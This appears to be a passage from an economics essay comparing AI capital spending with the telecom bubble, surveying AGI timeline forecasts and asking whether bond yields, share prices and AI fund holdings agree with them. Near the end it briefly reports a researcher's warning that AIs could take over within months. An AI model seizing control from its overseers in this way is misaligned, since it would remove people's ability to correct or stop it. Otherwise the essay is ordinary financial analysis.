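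An observer who treated telecom share prices in 1999 as a forecast would have been right that the internet would become essential, but badly wrong about when. The traffic that investors expected in 2000 would have arrived in about 2008 if traffic had kept doubling each year, and later if growth slowed, as it seems to have done. Traffic across the Atlantic grew by about 40% in 2005, according to *Light at End of Fiber Slump* (2006). For an investor who requires a 12% annual return, a profit that comes eight years late is worth only 40% as much, and lenders would not wait that long. The gains also went to people other than the original investors. Customers got cheap bandwidth, and by 2006 Google was considering unused fibre for its own long-term plans.

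### How AI spending differs

| | Telecom, around 2000 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment as a share of US GDP | About 1.5% at the peak | About 2.4% |
| Largest supplier's support for customers | 24% of Lucent's yearly revenue | Up to 53% of Nvidia's |
| Capacity | Mostly idle after the crash | In short supply |
| Useful life of the main asset | Decades for fibre | Six years or less for chips |

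The GDP figures come from Wachter and Wachter. They state that AI spending passed the telecom peak in 2025, but their own numbers put it at 1.2% of GDP that year, so it passed the peak in 2026. They expect it to reach 3.4% in 2027. The AI figures cover everything the five firms build, including Amazon's warehouses and projects abroad. The Nvidia figure compares the $189.5 billion maximum calculated earlier with twice the company's revenue for the half-year to July.

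The boom's main buyers are financially much stronger than Lucent's were. In 2024 Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta generated $451 billion in cash from their operations, by Tunguz's count, and spent $219 billion on long-lived assets. That advantage is shrinking quickly. The same four were due to spend $690 billion in 2026, and S&P Global Ratings expects the largest cloud companies to spend more than their operations bring in this year and next. As they borrow more, their building depends more on what investors think, which makes the boom more reflexive.

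Current shortages of AI capacity suggest that demand is strong today, but they are poor evidence about 2030. Microsoft and Amazon both reported shortages in 2025, and Anthropic has turned customers away. Telecom networks were also short of capacity in 1997, and they were mostly idle four years later.

A more important difference is that labs use extra computing to train better models, which may attract customers who had no use for the old ones. Laying more fibre didn't make the internet more useful once the existing lines had spare capacity. Building should therefore increase demand more for AI than it did at JANET.

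If AI demand arrived eight years late, less of what had been built to meet it would still be usable than was the case with phone networks. Phone companies could wait for traffic and thread better fibre through their existing ducts when it became available. The buildings and power connections of an AI boom would also keep their value, but the chips, which account for much of the cost, would be obsolete.

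## Do market prices agree with other forecasts of AI?

Investors in AI therefore have to be right about the date as well as the outcome. Other people forecast the date directly, in surveys, on forecasting websites and with models of AI progress. Their forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, and long-term bond yields fit the later dates much better than the earlier ones.

### What each forecast dates

The latest dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments), reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, an AI system must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful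 tasks in every mainly non-physical job, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, they expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also said 80% and, on the same assumption, expected AGI in 2047. People often quote the 2050 date without the assumption. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance doesn't pass 50% until about 2057.

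In about July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Barnett (2020) set the terms of the question in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The median was October 2033 in October 2025, so it moved about three years earlier in about nine months. For "weakly general" AI, which doesn't need a robot body, the July median was September 2027.

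The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly when an AI lab would rather have only its AIs doing research than the world's best human team working without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

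Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Several simple extrapolations they have tried since then mostly put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of their change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%.

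| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that could replace a lab's human researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that could do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, about July 2026 | General AI, including robotic abilities | Median November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI on sale at a limited cost | Median 2047, if it comes this century |
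| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI on sale at a limited cost | Median 2050, if it comes this century |

Few people have bet real money on when general AI will arrive. Exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket have listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by a certain date, but these depend on what one company chooses to say. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's criteria and has shown an expected date of 2036. That date is an average, which a few very late guesses can raise a lot, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Metaculus's median. Chow and colleagues suggested a market in long-run GDP growth instead, which would track transformative AI much more closely because it would pay out on living standards.

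### Do definitions explain the gap?

Part of the gap comes from definitions. A lab could build AI that does all white-collar work years before it sells that AI for less than five times a worker's wage, and the panel might take longer still to agree that this had happened. Mowshowitz also distinguishes when a system exists from when it affects the physical world. Prices should respond mostly to the system's effects.

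Metaculus's date is about 20 years earlier than the panel's, even though Metaculus's definition requires robotic abilities and the panel's does not. The forecasters must therefore disagree about AI itself.

The panel's answers also vary with the question. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will be at least as important as agriculture (24% for a "technology of the millennium" and 11% for something on the scale of the rise of humans). This outcome is closer to transformative AI than the AGI definition is, yet the median expert's chance of AGI by 2039 works out at only 20%. A few very high answers may explain some of the difference, since they can raise an average well above the median. Some experts may also expect AI to transform society before it meets the strict AGI definition.

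There are good reasons to think the panel's dates are too late. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had predicted some of the slowest progress, AI experts had done better but still predicted too little, and mostly only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. This is a reason to expect capable systems before 2050, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly they would change living standards.

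None of these forecasters needs a chipmaker's money, but their forecasts are not fully independent of AI financing. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added AI companies' revenue as one way to estimate when AI will automate coding (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). If suppliers' support lets a lab sell its models more cheaply, the lab's revenue may grow faster and bring the forecast date closer. The effect is probably small, because the three forecasters prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

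### What the forecasts would mean for prices

Comparing a forecast date for AGI with a bond yield requires an assumption about how AGI would affect people's incomes. Metaculus users expect the world economy to grow by 7.4% a year five years after AGI, and they give human extinction a 1% chance. Suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2027, 2029, 2033 or 2045, which roughly matches their spread of dates, and that growth then jumps from 2% to 7.4%. With impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 1, the 30-year real yield should be just under 7%. With risk aversion of 0.5, it should be about 4%. The actual yield was 2.75% in March.

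However, Metaculus users also expect only about 40% of Americans to have a job five years after AGI, compared with about 60% now. Workers who fear losing their jobs would save more, as in Maresca's second model, and their saving could keep yields low. So moderate yields don't refute the growth and jobs forecasts taken together. Only 35 people answered the growth question, though, and only 28 answered the jobs question.

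The expert panel's forecasts are easier to reconcile with bond yields. The panel's median forecasts imply about a 48% chance of AGI by 2056. If AGI made a dollar worth half as much to bondholders, that chance would add 0.9 percentage points to the 30-year yield. The yield without AI would then have to be about 1.8%, which is plausible.

Bond prices are inconsistent with the shortest timelines if AI would quickly make money worthless. If investors saw a 50% chance of that happening by the end of 2031, five-year real yields would be about 14 percentage points higher than otherwise. Either investors don't expect AI to automate white-collar work as soon as Lifland and colleagues do, or they expect money to keep its value for years afterwards.

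Share prices are closer to the optimists' forecasts, but may still imply less revenue than those forecasts do. Nine Metaculus users gave a 70% chance that the two largest labs would have a combined revenue above $1 trillion a year in 2030. In the earlier reverse valuation, $83 a share required Anthropic's revenue to reach about $319 billion a year by the end of 2030. If Anthropic is one of the two labs, the other would need about $680 billion for their combined revenue to reach $1 trillion.

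### Could believers profit from the gap?

Chow and colleagues argue that anyone who is sure the bond market is wrong should act on it. Such a person could sell long-term government bonds short, which pays off once other investors agree and yields rise, or borrow now at a fixed rate and repay later, when money will be worth little.

They put the value at stake at $1 trillion. Private investors owned about $17 trillion of Treasury bonds with an average *duration* of four years, so prices fall by about 4% for each point that yields rise. A 3-point rise would therefore lower the bonds' value by about $2 trillion, with slightly more than half of the loss coming from bonds longer than ten years. This rule overstates losses on long bonds when yields rise sharply. For a 3-point rise, it gives a 60% loss on a bond with a duration of 20 years, but a single payment due in 20 years would lose only 45%.

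A short seller waiting for yields to rise has to pay the interest on the bonds she has borrowed, and usually a fee, while earning only the short-term rate on her cash. Suppose the net cost is 2% a year, or 10% over five years. If yields will either rise by 3 points in that time or stay the same, she must think the rise is at least 22% likely for the trade to be worth making.

The bet on rising real yields would have made money so far. The 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% in March 2026, which would have cut the price of a 20-year payment by about a fifth. But Halperin thinks monetary policy probably explains the rise, so the profit is weak evidence that the theory was right. A believer in fast AI progress had a much better bet in Nvidia's shares, which rose more than tenfold over the same period.

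The larger problem is that a short seller must collect while money still has value. If a claim paid $100 the day after AI made money worthless, nobody would want to own it on the last day that money had value, so nobody would pay for it the day before, and so on back to today. A bet against bonds is equally useless if bond investors stay calm until money becomes worthless. Low yields may therefore show only that traders don't expect other traders to become alarmed within the next few years.

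Chow and colleagues reply that this objection needs AI to take over almost overnight. If growth accelerated for several years first, or AI caused visible disasters, yields would have time to rise. That is a good reply for slow transitions, but a professional trader who bets on the end of the world would lose her job if she were wrong and might not benefit even if she were right. Pension funds, which own many long bonds, have to plan to keep paying pensions.

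Believers also have too little money to correct the price themselves. Selling bonds short increases the amount other investors must own, much as extra government borrowing does. If short sales affected yields as strongly as the research on the Georgia runoff suggests government debt does, believers would have to short $19 trillion to $32 trillion of bonds to raise yields by 3 percentage points. That is more than all the Treasury bonds private investors owned in the 2023 estimate. Nobody knows whether the relationship holds at that scale, but a few rich believers clearly couldn't raise yields that much.

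Borrowing avoids the problem of timing, because the borrower gains even if nobody else ever agrees with her. A household with impatience of 1%, risk aversion of 1 and expected consumption growth of 2% would normally borrow only at real rates below 3%. At a real rate of 5%, it should borrow if it also thinks money has more than a 2% chance each year of becoming worthless, which adds up to about 45% over 30 years. Many people with short timelines would put the chance above that.

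People who believe in short AI timelines would struggle to borrow much, though. Lenders rarely make large unsecured loans that last for decades, and a mortgage requires a house and an income. Believers can also borrow from sceptics through bets, in which the sceptic usually pays now and the believer repays a larger sum later if AI hasn't arrived. In the comments on a post about *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a very fast takeoff, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. He acknowledged that a bank might offer better terms and advised believers to use up their bank loans first. But a few private bets and larger mortgages will not move Treasury yields.

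### Where believers have put their money

A few people who expect advanced AI soon have bet against bonds. Chow and colleagues noted in 2023 that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly that he was or had been short 30-year government bonds. By November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Christiano was warning that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a bet against 30-year bonds has very little time left to pay off.

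Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the best-documented believer in near-term AGI, chose to invest in shares and options. He argued in a 2024 essay that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and founded an investment firm, Situational Awareness, the same year. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, according to *Situational Awareness LP* (2026). Aschenbrenner is also among the people thanked for comments in the 2023 essay on bonds.

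Large US investment managers must publish their holdings of US-listed shares and options within 45 days of the end of each quarter, in a filing called a 13F. The filing leaves out short sales, government bonds and most private holdings, so it would not show a direct bet against Treasury bonds.

| Holdings on | Filed | Reported value | Notable contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | 18 May | $13.7 billion | $8.5 billion of put options on chip companies |
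| 30 June 2026 | 14 August | $20.3 billion | 24 positions, with semiconductors the largest industry |
| 30 September 2026 | November | About $1.6 billion | Rebuilt AI shares and options |

The March figures come from *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) and the June ones from Equibles' *Situational Awareness LP* (2026). Put options gain when shares fall, so they seem an odd holding for a fund that expects an AI boom. The fund was also buying bitcoin miners that were turning their sites into AI data centres, so it may have expected power and buildings to be scarcer than chips. Or it may have wanted insurance against a general fall in AI shares. The $8.5 billion is the value of the shares that the options covered, and the options themselves would have cost much less.

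In July the fund nearly collapsed. It had borrowed to buy AI investments, and when their prices fell, its lenders demanded more collateral. It sold a large part of its listed shares to Citadel, a much bigger investment firm, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, which means it had gained about 440% in the first half. Such swings are normal with borrowed money. A fund that owns $3 of shares for every $1 of its own money loses 65% when those shares fall by 22%.

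Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, warned that the cut might not be a retreat. The fund had rebuilt a substantial portfolio of AI shares and options before a selloff in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026). It seems to have sold in July because of its debts, not because Aschenbrenner changed his timeline. He has since told investors, "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." An investor who limits his bets this way moves prices less than his confidence would suggest.

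His fund was also small compared with the bond market. The Georgia estimates imply that if it had sold short $20.3 billion of Treasury bonds, long-term yields would have risen by about 0.003 percentage points.

### When should a forecaster defer to prices?

It depends on whether prices would have moved if the event were really coming. Suppose a forecaster's own research gives transformative AI by 2036 a probability of p. Let v be the chance that, if it were coming, bond yields would already have risen far more than they have. If yields would have stayed moderate in every future without it, then after looking at the bond market her probability should be

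(1 − v) × p / (1 − v × p)

| Chance that yields would have reacted (v) | Her own estimate is 20% | Her own estimate is 50% | Her own estimate is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% | 64% |

A forecaster might start at 50%. For yields to have reacted, bond investors would have had to see transformative AI coming, have enough money and time to act on it, and respond in a way that raised yields rather than lowering them by saving more out of fear. If she gives these steps chances of 50%, 50% and 70%, each assuming the ones before it, v is about 18% and her estimate falls only to 45%. If she gives each step 80%, v is 51% and her estimate falls to 33%. Even a forecaster with a fairly high opinion of bond investors should therefore lower her estimate by only about a third.

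She should defer to the market much more on a question like Roll's, because orange juice traders were well informed and collected their profits within days. If v is 95%, a forecaster who expected a freeze with 50% confidence should drop to about 5% when the juice price doesn't move. Some questions about AI are similar, such as how many chips Nvidia will sell next year. Many investors study them, and money will still be valuable when the answers come out.

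The formula also assumes that she reached her 50% without using market prices. If she based it partly on bond yields being moderate, applying the formula would count the same evidence twice.
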